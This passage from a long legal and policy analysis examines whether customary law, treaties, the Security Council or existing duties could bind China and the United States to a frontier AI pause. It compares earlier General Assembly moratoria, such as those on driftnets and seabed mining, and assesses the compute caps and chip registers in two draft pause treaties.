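Even if a customary rule did form, a state would be exempt under Conclusion 15, but only if it had objected while the rule was forming. The exemption lasts as long as the state maintains its objection, which must be clear, persistent and known to other states.

The United States has already told the Security Council that rapid progress in AI is no reason to pause. It would have to keep objecting, which might be difficult across changes of government. If one president accepted a duty to pause and the next rejected it, the second could not easily claim that the United States had objected consistently.

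China's record is less clear. If it abstained on a pause resolution without explanation, other governments could later argue that it had never objected. A state's failure to react over time may be evidence that it accepts a rule, if it was able to react and the circumstances called for a response. China could protect itself by stating after the vote that it did not regard a pause as a legal duty, and repeating this whenever the subject came up again. It could still call for stronger AI governance.

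During debate, some members of the International Law Commission thought that Conclusion 15, which sets out the persistent objector rule, went beyond identifying custom and dealt with how custom forms. The Commission also left open how the rule applies to peremptory norms, which no state may set aside, such as the ban on genocide. A temporary halt to AI training is very far from having that status.

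The exemption would matter more to a smaller opponent such as Argentina. A pause that both leading AI powers rejected from the beginning would probably never become customary law, so neither would need an exemption. If both accepted it, the rule might still form despite Argentina's objection, but the objection could keep it from applying to Argentina.

### A pause treaty that China had not joined

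Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rule that a treaty does not bind a non-party without its consent. China is a party to the Convention, while the United States signed but never ratified it. This difference matters little here because the rule is also customary law.

Under Article 35, a treaty creates an obligation for a third state only if the parties intend it to and that state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. Under Article 36, if the parties intend to give a third state a right, they may presume that the state agrees until it indicates otherwise. A state that uses the right must respect any conditions on it. Under Article 37, an obligation that a third state has accepted can generally be changed only if both that state and the parties agree.

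Suppose a pause treaty offered every country access to a shared safety laboratory, on condition that users report their large training runs. China could accept the offer without joining the treaty, but it would then have to report its large training runs for as long as it used the laboratory. If it declined, it would have no obligations under the treaty.

Article 38 also leaves open the possibility that a treaty rule could become binding on non-parties as custom. According to the International Law Commission, a treaty may record an existing customary rule, consolidate an emerging one, or lead states to develop a new one. No customary duty to pause exists, so supporters of a pause would have to rely on the second or third route. The Court has warned against concluding too readily that a treaty has generated new custom.

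The parties' compliance with a treaty would be weak evidence of a customary rule, since they might simply be honouring the treaty. The Commission therefore gives particular value to how states outside the treaty behave, and how parties behave towards them. If 150 states joined a pause treaty while China and the United States kept training frontier models, the conduct of those two countries would be evidence against a customary rule, and theirs is the restraint that would best support one.

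A numerical limit could in principle become customary international law. The International Court of Justice found in 1985 that the exclusive economic zone, in which a coastal state controls resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore, had become customary law through state practice. But in 1951 it refused to treat a ten-mile limit for bays as a general rule, because countries used different limits. Compute caps would have the same problem if governments chose different numbers. A twelve-month pause would also probably expire before a settled practice formed.

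### A Security Council decision and the veto

To impose a pause on governments that opposed it, the Security Council would first have to find under Article 39 that frontier AI development threatened the peace. Article 41 allows the Council to order measures short of force, including but not limited to economic and communications restrictions. Article 2(7), which generally bars the UN from intervening in domestic matters, would not protect a state from these enforcement measures.

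The Council has used these powers to make rules for every country. In September 2001, after the attacks on the United States, it adopted Resolution 1373, which required all states to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, required them to pass and enforce laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. Unlike sanctions against a single country, both resolutions required states in general to regulate people and organisations at home.

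The Security Council could model a pause on Resolution 1540 by requiring all states to prohibit anyone under their jurisdiction from training an AI system above a stated limit. The Council gives orders to governments, and they would then have to apply the limit to the private companies that build the models. But Resolution 1540 did not require the permanent members to give up their own nuclear weapons. China and the United States would have much more to lose from a pause, because it would stop projects that they regard as sources of national strength.

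China or the United States could veto a Security Council decision to impose a pause under Article 27, even if the other fourteen members voted for it. But an abstention does not count as a veto, under a long-standing practice that the International Court of Justice accepted in 1971. In 2011 China abstained on Resolution 1973, which authorised force in Libya, and the Council adopted it with ten votes. If China and the United States both abstained on a pause and the other thirteen members voted for it, the decision would bind them both.

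The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain in some Council votes. Gaston reports that during the Assembly's 2025–26 session, several states circulated a draft encouraging greater respect for that rule but did not formally submit it. The rule applies to decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes, not to Chapter VII measures, so it would not stop either country from vetoing a binding pause.

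The Security Council could impose a pause on a country without a veto, such as India or Israel, over its government's objections if all five permanent members and four others supported it. China and the United States could therefore use the Council to extend their own agreement to everyone else, provided the other permanent members did not object, but the Council is a poor way to force an agreement on those two.

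The drafters would also have to consider how to end the pause. If the Council imposed it indefinitely, lifting it would normally take another decision, which any permanent member could veto even if every other country wanted the pause to end. A fixed end date would avoid this by requiring a new vote to continue the pause. China and the United States would have good reason to insist on an end date.

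### States outside the UN

Article 2(6) of the United Nations Charter requires the UN to ensure that non-member states act in accordance with the Charter's principles, so far as necessary for international peace and security. It is sometimes mistaken for a general power over those states. The article does not apply to China or the United States, because both are UN members and would remain members if they voted against a resolution.

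Article 2(6) of the UN Charter, which covers non-members, would do little even against a state that had never joined the UN. The principles in Article 2 include settling disputes peacefully and refraining from aggression, but not limiting computing or following the Assembly's recommendations, so a non-member would have no stronger duty to pause than China. Taiwan matters most in practice, because it makes most of the world's most advanced chips and has no UN seat. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, which makes Article 2(6) even harder to apply.

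### Do states already have a duty to regulate AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction, so no new resolution or treaty is needed to create that duty. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should not delay preventive measures against serious and irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. They connect it with the right to life, which they say requires states to protect people actively as well as refrain from killing them.

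They argue that the possible harm is large enough to require action, without claiming that extinction is likely. They note that most experts who warn of extinction regard its probability as unclear. They also consider the precautionary principle a general principle of international law. If they are right, China would owe the duty even if it voted against a resolution and refused to join a treaty.

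The argument's weak point is the legal status of the precautionary principle. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact scope is still debated. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. Lawyers have applied the principle mainly to the environment and potentially harmful technologies, and a government opposed to a pause would contest extending it to extinction by AI.

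A duty to regulate also does not necessarily require a pause. A government could claim to have taken precautions if it required independent tests before release, licensed large training runs or secured its data centres more tightly. To derive a pause from the general duty, supporters would have to show that lesser measures would be inadequate. Governments could also argue that a pause carries risks, such as delayed medical treatments or a lead for whoever cheats, and the precautionary principle does not establish which danger should take priority.

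The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is one of the main treaties that protect the right to life. An argument based on it would have a firmer legal basis against the United States, which has ratified it, than against China, which has signed but not ratified it. But the United States generally maintains that the covenant applies only within American territory, so it would dispute that it owed any duty to people abroad. Customary international law might fill some of these gaps, but supporters would have to prove what it required.

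States have an older and narrower duty that is easier to defend, which is not to knowingly allow their territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. The International Court of Justice applied it in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court found Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning. If a government knew that AI agents in one of its data centres were attacking foreign hospitals and did nothing, the countries affected would have a serious legal claim.

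That duty might require a government to stop the attack and take reasonable care to prevent another, but it would not normally require the government to halt a larger training run that had harmed nobody. A General Assembly resolution might help slightly by providing evidence of what governments considered reasonable care. Testing and containment are easier to justify on this basis than a worldwide pause.

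Instead of asking states to pause, the Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice what the law already requires. The answer could clarify existing duties, but it would take time and might not help. The Court took almost 19 months to answer the request about nuclear weapons. Twenty-eight states, including the United States but not China, filed written statements in that case. An unfavourable opinion on AI could leave campaigners worse off, since opponents would cite it against any claim that states have a duty to pause.

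### China and the United States

The United States has the same legal freedom as China to refuse a pause, although questions about enforcement usually single out China. The Assembly can ask both countries to pause but cannot require it. Each can decline a treaty and can veto a Security Council decision. Neither accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so another state could not normally sue either of them there for refusing to pause unless a specific agreement gave the Court authority over the case.

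China's past statements don't bind it to a pause. Its ambassador accepted no duty to stop development when he made his "pause button" remark in 2023. China's AI regulations count as state practice, but they regulate development while allowing it to continue.

American practice doesn't help the case for a customary rule either. The federal government has openly rejected a pause, so its record of objection is clearer than China's. If an American state restricted frontier training, that would also count as practice, but the International Law Commission usually gives more weight to the conduct of a central government. Other countries could still use trade or access to chips to pressure China or the United States, but that would not turn a recommendation into a legal duty.

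| Route | What it would take to bind an unwilling state | Result for China and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | Not possible, because the Assembly can only recommend a pause | No duty for either, however it votes |
| Customary law | General practice and a belief that the law requires it, without persistent objection by the state | No customary duty to pause exists, and their opposition would probably prevent one |
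| Treaty | Written acceptance of the obligation, or a customary rule that develops from the treaty | No duty for either while it stays outside and no such rule has formed |
| Security Council decision | A threat to the peace, nine votes and no veto | Either can block it, but it would bind both if they abstained and it passed |
| Charter Article 2(6) | A state outside the UN and a breach of the Charter's principles | Does not apply, because both are members |
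| Existing duties to prevent harm | Proof that the duty exists and that only a pause would satisfy it | Both must take care over known harm to other states, but a duty to pause remains unproven |

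## What happened after earlier General Assembly moratoria?

Governments have sometimes stopped an activity after the General Assembly asked them to, although it could not force them. The clearest example is large-scale driftnet fishing, where the main fleets left the high seas by the end of 1992 after the United States threatened trade sanctions against countries that continued. The Assembly's requests on seabed mining, the death penalty, human cloning and anti-satellite missile tests had no comparable backing, and states that objected to them mostly did not change their plans. Governments followed resolutions on weapons in outer space and on nuclear weapons with treaties. Both superpowers joined the space treaty, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

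### Deep seabed mining

In the 1960s, companies became interested in manganese nodules, lumps of metal ore on the ocean floor beyond any country's waters. Developing countries feared that a few industrial states would take the best sites before anyone had agreed on rules. The UN General Assembly (1969) declared in resolution 2574 D that until an international regime existed, states and persons "are bound to refrain from all activities of exploitation" in this area. It also said that nobody should recognise a claim to any part of it.

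The UN General Assembly's *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969) received 62 votes in favour and 28 against, with 28 abstentions, according to the UN's voting record. *Freedom of the High Seas Versus the Common Heritage of Mankind* (Brown, 1983) lists the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and Canada among the opponents. These were the states most likely to be able to mine the seabed. Many governments that would not accept a halt were willing to study the subject. Two weeks before the vote, a committee had approved a request for further work on international machinery for the seabed by 99 votes to 1, with 13 abstentions (United Nations, 1969).

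The word "bound" did not make the resolution legally binding. The US State Department's legal adviser told the Senate that it was "recommendatory and not obligatory", though he accepted that the United States had to consider it in good faith. A year later, the UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970), which called the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, passed by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. It drew wider support partly because its commitment was looser. Brown records that Britain said the declaration had no binding force, and that Australia described its principles as general guidelines for a future regime.

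While governments negotiated that regime, the leading industrial states wrote their own mining laws: the United States and West Germany in 1980, Britain and France in 1981, and the Soviet Union in 1982. The United States, Germany and Britain then rejected the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, chiefly because of its seabed rules, according to the International Seabed Authority (2022), which now administers those rules. The Assembly adopted a revised agreement in 1994. Germany and Britain later joined, but the United States never has.

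No company mined the deep seabed commercially during those 25 years, so states did in a sense comply, but little of this was due to the resolution. Greenberg Traurig's *NOAA Finalizes Changes to Deep Seabed Mining Regulations*, a law firm's briefing, attributes the weak demand for American permits to missing technology, poor environmental data and difficult economics. The American agency in charge had issued exploration licences but never a commercial extraction permit.

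That may soon change. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up seabed mining permits, including for international waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, expected a decision on its US permit application by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The Seabed Authority's members ended their 2026 session without agreeing on a mining code. More than 45 countries now support a new moratorium until scientists understand the environmental effects, according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026).

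The 1969 seabed resolution shows the risk of open-ended conditions. The Assembly asked states to wait for an international regime, and they took 25 years to create one that most industrial states would accept. A pause in AI development that lasted "until an international regime exists" could face the same difficulty. Seabed miners had little reason to hurry in 1969, but AI developers already have a working technology and paying customers.

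### Driftnets on the high seas

Large-scale driftnets hang vertically in the water, sometimes stretching for tens of kilometres, and catch dolphins, turtles and seabirds along with the squid or tuna the crews want. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had the largest driftnet fleets in the North Pacific in the 1980s.

The General Assembly adopted resolution 44/225 without a vote in December 1989, recommending that moratoria on large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas be in place by 30 June 1992. The resolution allowed an exception for regions where states adopted effective conservation measures based on sound statistical analysis, which gave fishing nations a chance to show that they could manage the harm.

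By December 1991 most governments did not think they had shown it. In resolution 46/215, the UN General Assembly (1991) asked states to halve their driftnet fishing effort by 30 June 1992 and to implement a full global moratorium by 31 December, without the earlier exception. The Assembly adopted this text by consensus too, according to the US State Department's *U.S. to Enforce Moratorium on Driftnet Fishing* (1993). Japan, the most important fishing nation, had given way the previous month, announcing that it would end its driftnet fishing.

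American pressure had a lot to do with that. Congress had passed a law on driftnets in 1987 and strengthened it in 1990. According to NOAA, the US oceans and fisheries agency, an official finding against a fishing nation allowed the president to embargo its products, within the limits of world trade rules. Japan sold far more than fish to the United States, so even a small risk of a wider trade dispute outweighed the value of driftnet fishing.

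In November 1992, eight weeks before the deadline, the United States enacted the High Seas Driftnet Fisheries Enforcement Act, partly to enforce resolution 46/215. Once the Secretary of Commerce identifies a country whose nationals or vessels use large driftnets on the high seas, officials must follow a fixed sequence:

- The United States denies port privileges to that country's driftnet vessels.
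- The president opens consultations with its government.
- If the consultations fail within 90 days, the president bans imports of its fish, fish products and sport fishing equipment.
- If those measures don't work within six months, the president may extend the embargo to other products.

A threat is more credible when it follows a fixed sequence, because an administration can't easily set the sequence aside to please an ally. For example, in 1996 a US trade court ordered the US government to identify Italy over its driftnet vessels in the Mediterranean, and Italy then agreed on a plan to convert its fleet.

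The main Asian fleets stopped large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas around the deadline. Taiwan stopped as well, although it had no seat in the Assembly. Trade pressure explains its decision better than respect for the UN does. Some illegal driftnet fishing continued, but on a much smaller scale.

The Assembly reaffirmed the moratorium without a vote in *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing and its impact on the living marine resources* (1993). The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Large-Scale Pelagic Drift-Net Fishing and Its Impact on the Living Marine Resources* reports that a committee approved another text by consensus in 1994, with Argentina, Singapore and South Africa among its sponsors. The Assembly again pressed states to comply in *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing* (1996). According to a later United Nations report, a growing number of states and regional fisheries bodies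 had passed laws or taken other measures. The US Congress barred American officials from entering any international agreement that would prevent full implementation of resolution 46/215, and that rule is now part of the US Code.

American sanctions might have ended the fishery without the UN, but the resolutions helped in two ways. They gave every country the same deadline, so no fleet had to stop while its competitors kept fishing. They also gave the United States an answer to the charge that it was imposing its own environmental standards on others. That charge had some credibility because a world trade panel had ruled against an American ban on Mexican tuna in September 1991.

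### The death penalty

The Assembly first called for a moratorium on executions, with a view to abolishing the death penalty, in resolution 62/149 of December 2007. The vote was 104 to 54, with 29 abstentions. It has returned to the subject regularly since, most recently in 2026. On 13 November, the Third Committee, which deals with human rights, approved a new text introduced by Mexico. The vote was 133 to 33, with 16 abstentions, according to Business Standard's *India votes against UNGA resolution seeking moratorium on death penalty* (2026). That article describes it as a vote of the full Assembly, but The Tribune's *Travesty to term capital punishment state-inflicted death* places it in the committee. The opponents included China, India, Iran, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United States.

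Committee votes give the most consistent comparison over time.

| Year | For, against, abstaining | Paragraph on states' right to choose their own penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 99–52–33 | Not in the text |
| 2018 | 123–36–30 | Added by 96–73–14 |
| 2022 | 126–37–24 | Added by 103–68–13 |
| 2024 | 131–36–21 | Added by 105–65–13 |
| 2026 | 133–33–16 | In the text |

Dawn's *UN seeks moratorium on death penalty* reports the 2007 result, and the United Nations' *Daily Noon Briefing* gives the 2018 figures. The UN meeting reports *Missing Persons, Extrajudicial Executions, Death Penalty Moratorium among Rights Questions* and *Texts on Trafficking in Women and Girls, Death Penalty Moratorium* give the figures for 2022 and 2024, respectively.

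Support has grown steadily for both the moratorium and the paragraph on national sovereignty. Singapore introduced that paragraph as an amendment in 2018, 2022 and 2024, calling it neutral and simple. In 2024 the moratorium and the amendment received a combined 236 votes in favour. The General Assembly has 193 members, so at least 43 states must have voted for both. These states were willing to call for a halt as long as the same text confirmed their right not to follow it. A resolution calling for an AI pause would probably draw a similar amendment.

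The moratorium's supporters can point to a long trend towards abolition. By the end of 2025, 113 countries had abolished the death penalty, the Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported, compared with about 90 in 2007. But the trend began well before the first resolution, and votes in the Assembly often follow changes at home. Zambia abolished the death penalty in 2022 and voted for the moratorium for the first time in 2024. Some governments have also withdrawn their support. Amnesty International's *UN member states move closer to rejecting death penalty as lawful punishment* (2024) records that Guinea and Uganda went from voting in favour in 2022 to abstaining in 2024.

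The states that execute the most people have not stopped. Ta Nea reports that Amnesty counted at least 2,707 executions in 17 countries in 2025, up from 1,518 in 2024 and the highest figure since 1981. Iran carried out at least 2,159 of them and accounted for more than nine-tenths of the increase. The United States carried out 47, its highest total since 2009. Amnesty's count excludes China, which treats the figures as a state secret and probably executes thousands of people a year.

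The resolution may have encouraged governments that had already stopped executions to make the change permanent, but it has not visibly restrained Iran or China. Simply repeating it may not help. The lawyer Iain MacGibbon, whom Brown quotes, questioned whether the twentieth resolution in a series strengthens the demand or merely draws attention to the failure of the first nineteen.

### Human cloning

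The *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning*, which the General Assembly adopted in 2005 as resolution 59/280, called on members to ban all human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, according to the United Nations. China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and South Korea voted against.

Governments had set out to negotiate a binding treaty in 2001, and nearly all wanted to ban the cloning of babies. They disagreed about therapeutic cloning, which means creating cloned embryos to obtain stem cells for research. The United States and its allies wanted to ban both kinds of cloning, while Britain and others would accept only a ban on cloning babies. The treaty failed, and the declaration took its place, as UN News' *UN committee approves international declaration against human cloning* explains.

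Opponents of the UN's 2005 resolution against human cloning immediately said that the divided vote meant it lacked political weight (Times Higher Education, *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents*, 2005). Britain and other countries that allowed therapeutic cloning said their research would continue unchanged (Progress Educational Trust, *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*). The resolution's "inasmuch as" wording also let a government argue that its research was compatible with human dignity and so not covered by the request.

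Even a vote in favour did not guarantee a national ban. The United States had campaigned for the broad prohibition, yet in 2013 researchers in Oregon announced that they had obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. No federal law prohibited the work. There is no credible evidence that a cloned baby has been born, but many countries had already banned reproductive cloning before 2005, and most scientists considered it dangerous.

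In the failed negotiations for a cloning treaty, supporters of a broad ban gave up a binding agreement on the part that almost everyone accepted, and got a weaker text that covered everything. Similarly, campaigners who want to stop the training, deployment and sale of frontier models all at once could lose the support of governments that would accept a limit on training alone.

### Anti-satellite missile tests

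A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile flies from the earth's surface or the air to its target without entering orbit. If it hits a satellite, the debris can threaten other spacecraft for years. Russia's test in November 2021 created about 1,500 trackable pieces and endangered the seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*.

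In April 2022 the United States announced that it would no longer conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. It then proposed a resolution to the UN General Assembly. *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022) called on all states to make the same commitment. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 77/41 on 7 December, with 155 votes in favour, 9 against and 9 abstentions, according to the UN voting record. China and Russia voted against it, objecting that it left states free to develop and keep the missiles. They preferred their own proposed treaty on weapons in space. India abstained, SpaceNews reported.

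Only the United States, Russia, China and India have demonstrated a direct-ascent antisatellite missile, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Antisatellite Missile Tests*, so the 155 states that voted for the resolution included just one of the four whose conduct mattered most. Ten countries, including the United States, had pledged not to test these missiles according to Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022), and 37 had done so by October 2023. Most of them had no such missile to test. Their pledges could still be useful, because a country that has promised not to test would be damaged politically if it started.

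No other destructive test is publicly known to have taken place in the two years after the vote, but this is weak evidence that the resolution worked. China, the United States, India and Russia each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile between 2007 and 2021, or four tests in about 15 years. If tests happen at random at that rate, the chance of two years without one is nearly 60 per cent, even if the resolution had no effect.

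The United States gave up little by stopping its anti-satellite missile tests, because it already knew that the missiles could hit a satellite and it could keep them. A rival could therefore see the resolution as an American attempt to preserve an advantage. China might see an American proposal to pause frontier AI development the same way if American models were ahead. If China made the proposal while its own models were behind, it would invite the suspicion that it wanted to close the gap.

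### From a resolution to a treaty

A resolution can lead quickly to a treaty when the main powers want one, as happened with weapons in outer space. In resolution 1884, adopted without a vote in October 1963, the Assembly welcomed American and Soviet statements that neither country intended to station nuclear weapons in space, and called on all states to refrain from doing so. Two months later, it unanimously adopted resolution 1962, a declaration of legal principles for space. The Outer Space Treaty, which made these commitments legally binding, opened for signature in January 1967 and entered into force that October.

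The two superpowers had agreed on the main point before the Assembly acted. Neither needed nuclear weapons in orbit, since its ground-based missiles could already reach the other. The People's Republic of China did not hold China's UN seat at the time and took no part in the votes. It joined the treaty only in 1983, so the two leading space powers committed themselves without waiting for every future rival.

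The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came about very differently. In resolution 71/258 of December 2016, the Assembly decided to convene a conference to negotiate it. The Assembly could do this on its own authority because calling a conference doesn't oblige any state to attend. The vote was 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations.

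The conference adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention, less than seven months after the Assembly had called for it. Negotiations moved quickly partly because the nuclear-armed states stayed away. The treaty entered into force in January 2021 and now has more than 70 parties, but none of them has nuclear weapons, so it does not oblige any state to dismantle a warhead.

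Supporters of the nuclear ban, who never expected the nuclear powers to sign at once, hoped to stigmatise the weapons, discourage banks from financing them and strengthen opposition inside allied countries. That strategy may take decades. Campaigners for an AI pause usually argue that the danger is a few years away, so they have less time for stigma to work.

### Five features compared

Five features help explain why these requests led to different results: whether the states doing the activity supported the request, how easily others could detect a breach, how much those states had to give up to stop, whether outsiders imposed penalties, and whether governments kept returning to the subject. In the table, "good" means the feature made stopping more likely, and "poor" means it made stopping less likely. The ratings are judgements, and for the two treaties they cover the whole path from resolution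 to treaty.

| Case | Support of states doing it | Detection | Cost of stopping | Outside enforcement | Follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed mining | Poor | Good | Good | Poor | Good | No commercial mining, mostly for other reasons |
| Driftnets | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Good | Good | Main fleets stopped |
| Death penalty | Poor | Mixed | Mixed | Poor | Good | More countries abolished it, but the main users continued |
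| Human cloning | Poor | Poor | Mixed | Poor | Poor | Research continued |
| Anti-satellite tests | Mixed | Good | Good | Poor | Mixed | Many pledges, few from states with the missiles |
| Weapons in space | Good | Mixed | Good | Poor | Good | Treaty with both superpowers |
| Nuclear weapons ban | Poor | Mixed | Poor | Poor | Good | Treaty without nuclear-armed states |
| Frontier AI pause | Poor | Mixed | Poor | Poor | Up to the sponsor | Not yet tried |

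Neither easy detection nor repeated follow-up was enough on its own. A fleet of seabed mining ships would be easy to detect, but that did not persuade the industrial states to accept the 1969 resolution. The Assembly has repeated its call for a moratorium on the death penalty for almost 20 years without changing Iran's conduct.

States that clearly gave something up or renounced an option did so for one of two reasons. In space, the main powers agreed with each other and had little to lose. With driftnets, a large market made continuing more expensive than stopping. Neither condition currently holds for an AI pause.

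The United States has rejected a pause outright, and China seems likely to abstain at best, so support is weak among the states developing frontier AI. A joint American and Chinese decision in favor of a pause would immediately strengthen that support and make the space precedent relevant, but a larger majority among states without frontier developers would do neither.

A large training run is hard to hide, but inspectors would have trouble telling from outside whether a data centre was training a new model or running an old one. The driftnet moratorium does not have this problem because the nets have no comparable second use.

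Stopping frontier AI development would cause large losses, and unusually few companies and governments would bear most of them. Companies would delay products and might lose investors, while governments would fear for their military and economic position. Japan could give up one kind of fishing without changing its place in the world. Neither Washington nor Beijing believes it could do the same with frontier AI, so nuclear weapons are a closer comparison in this respect.

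Outside enforcement is a weak prospect because the country best placed to supply it is also the one most opposed to a pause. The United States used access to its market to put pressure on driftnet-fishing nations, and it could use its influence over advanced chips in a similar way. If it came to support a pause, it could put strong pressure on smaller countries. China would be harder to move, since it has its own chip industry and can retaliate. If the United States continued to refuse, no other country could threaten it as effectively as it once threatened the fishing nations. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea control important parts of the chip supply, but they rely on American protection.

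Follow-up is the only factor largely within the sponsor's control. The driftnet and death penalty resolutions show that members will keep returning to a subject for a long time if somebody organises the votes.

### How much weight can seven cases bear?

Seven cases are too few to show which feature matters most. If each of the five features is rated only good or poor, there are 32 possible combinations, and these cases cover a handful of them. Several features also tend to occur together. For example, states are more willing to support a halt when they give up little by it, so a comparison this small cannot separate the effect of their support from the effect of how much they give up.

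Another problem is that these cases are not a random sample, since they are all well documented and still debated. The Assembly also urged a halt to nuclear tests in the early 1960s and called for a moratorium on exports of anti-personnel landmines in 1993. Including those and less familiar requests could change the pattern. Some resolutions may also look effective because governments ask for a halt only once they expect to get it, as Japan's announcement a month before the 1991 driftnet vote suggests.

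In five of the seven cases, important states refused to support the request or stayed outside the resulting treaty. There is no clear evidence in any of the five that a resolution made such a state give up something it wanted to keep. But even if these cases were a random sample, zero successes in five would be consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate of up to 45 per cent. The history therefore can't establish that an AI pause resolution would fail.

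The individual histories are more useful than the count because they show how each result came about. The driftnet documents connect the Assembly's deadline to an American law and a specific threat to imports. A sponsor who cites driftnets as a precedent for an AI pause should be able to name the government that would make a similar threat and explain why the United States or China would give in.

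## What would a treaty have to add for a pause to hold?

A treaty would have to make the pause binding, let governments check each other's compliance, and set penalties for continuing development. A General Assembly resolution does none of these by itself. Researchers have already written full draft treaties, and the obligation is the easy part. Inspectors could probably find large data centres, but nobody has a dependable way to find small groups of chips or secret research. The penalties would also work much better against a small country than against China.

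Two draft treaties contain most of what would have to be added. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a short text that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with present methods would cause human extinction. Neither draft came from a government, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for theirs does not yet exist.

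### What states would promise

Under Article II of Miotti's treaty, each party would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of civilian and military AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP. Systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would remain legal, but their developers and users would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits. Another clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much compute they used.

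The words "possession and use" make this much harsher than a halt to new training. By Scher and colleagues' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these had been published for anyone to download, so governments would have to stop people from running models they already had.

Scher and colleagues chose the same cap but applied it only to training. In Article I the parties promise not to build superintelligence, and Article IV sets the compute limits. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. A new training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval. The developer would first have to open its training code and data to the treaty's technical staff, and then inspectors from the United States and China, both present at the facility, would each have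 to agree in writing.

Under this draft, the university could train the model described at the start, which took about 10²³ FLOP, only after an American and a Chinese inspector had signed. The company's run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be 60 times the cap. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal to train. The drafters set the cap below the frontier to leave a margin for better algorithms. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

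A cap also has to specify which operations count. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Read literally, his treaty would not count most of the operations in a modern training run. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting the total operations in whatever format the developer used or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

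### Registering the chips

Governments can't enforce a cap on training without knowing where the chips are. Miotti's Article V has parties report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, but sets no threshold for "large". It leaves the rules for visits by independent evaluators to later negotiation, and Article VI does the same for the agency that would enforce the treaty.

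Scher and colleagues set the limit at the computing power of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Each government would have 120 days to find every larger cluster, move it into a declared facility and submit a register, which it would then update every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but would need permission to move them. Article VI extends the tracking to new chips from the factory onwards and allows a limit on how many the world makes each year.

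The limit of 16 chips makes sense only alongside the cap of 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit format. If each chip sustains half of that, which the drafters call realistic but optimistic, 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would need 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years, of uninterrupted work to reach the cap. At 30 per cent of their maximum, they would need more than three years.

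The same cluster would reach the 10²³ FLOP limit for retraining an old model in only 73 days. The register therefore does much more to enforce the ban on large new models than the ban on improving existing ones.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | When the drafters expect governments to have registered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
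| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The times are rounded from Scher and colleagues. Their schedule conflicts with Article V of their draft, which gives governments 120 days to register everything above 16 chips. The last column schedules clusters of about that size for the second year, so many honest governments would be in breach on day 121. An owner might also split 160 chips among ten sites. The draft forbids linking such sites, but if the owner linked them anyway without losing speed, the chips would reach the cap in 73 days.

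### How better algorithms wear the cap away

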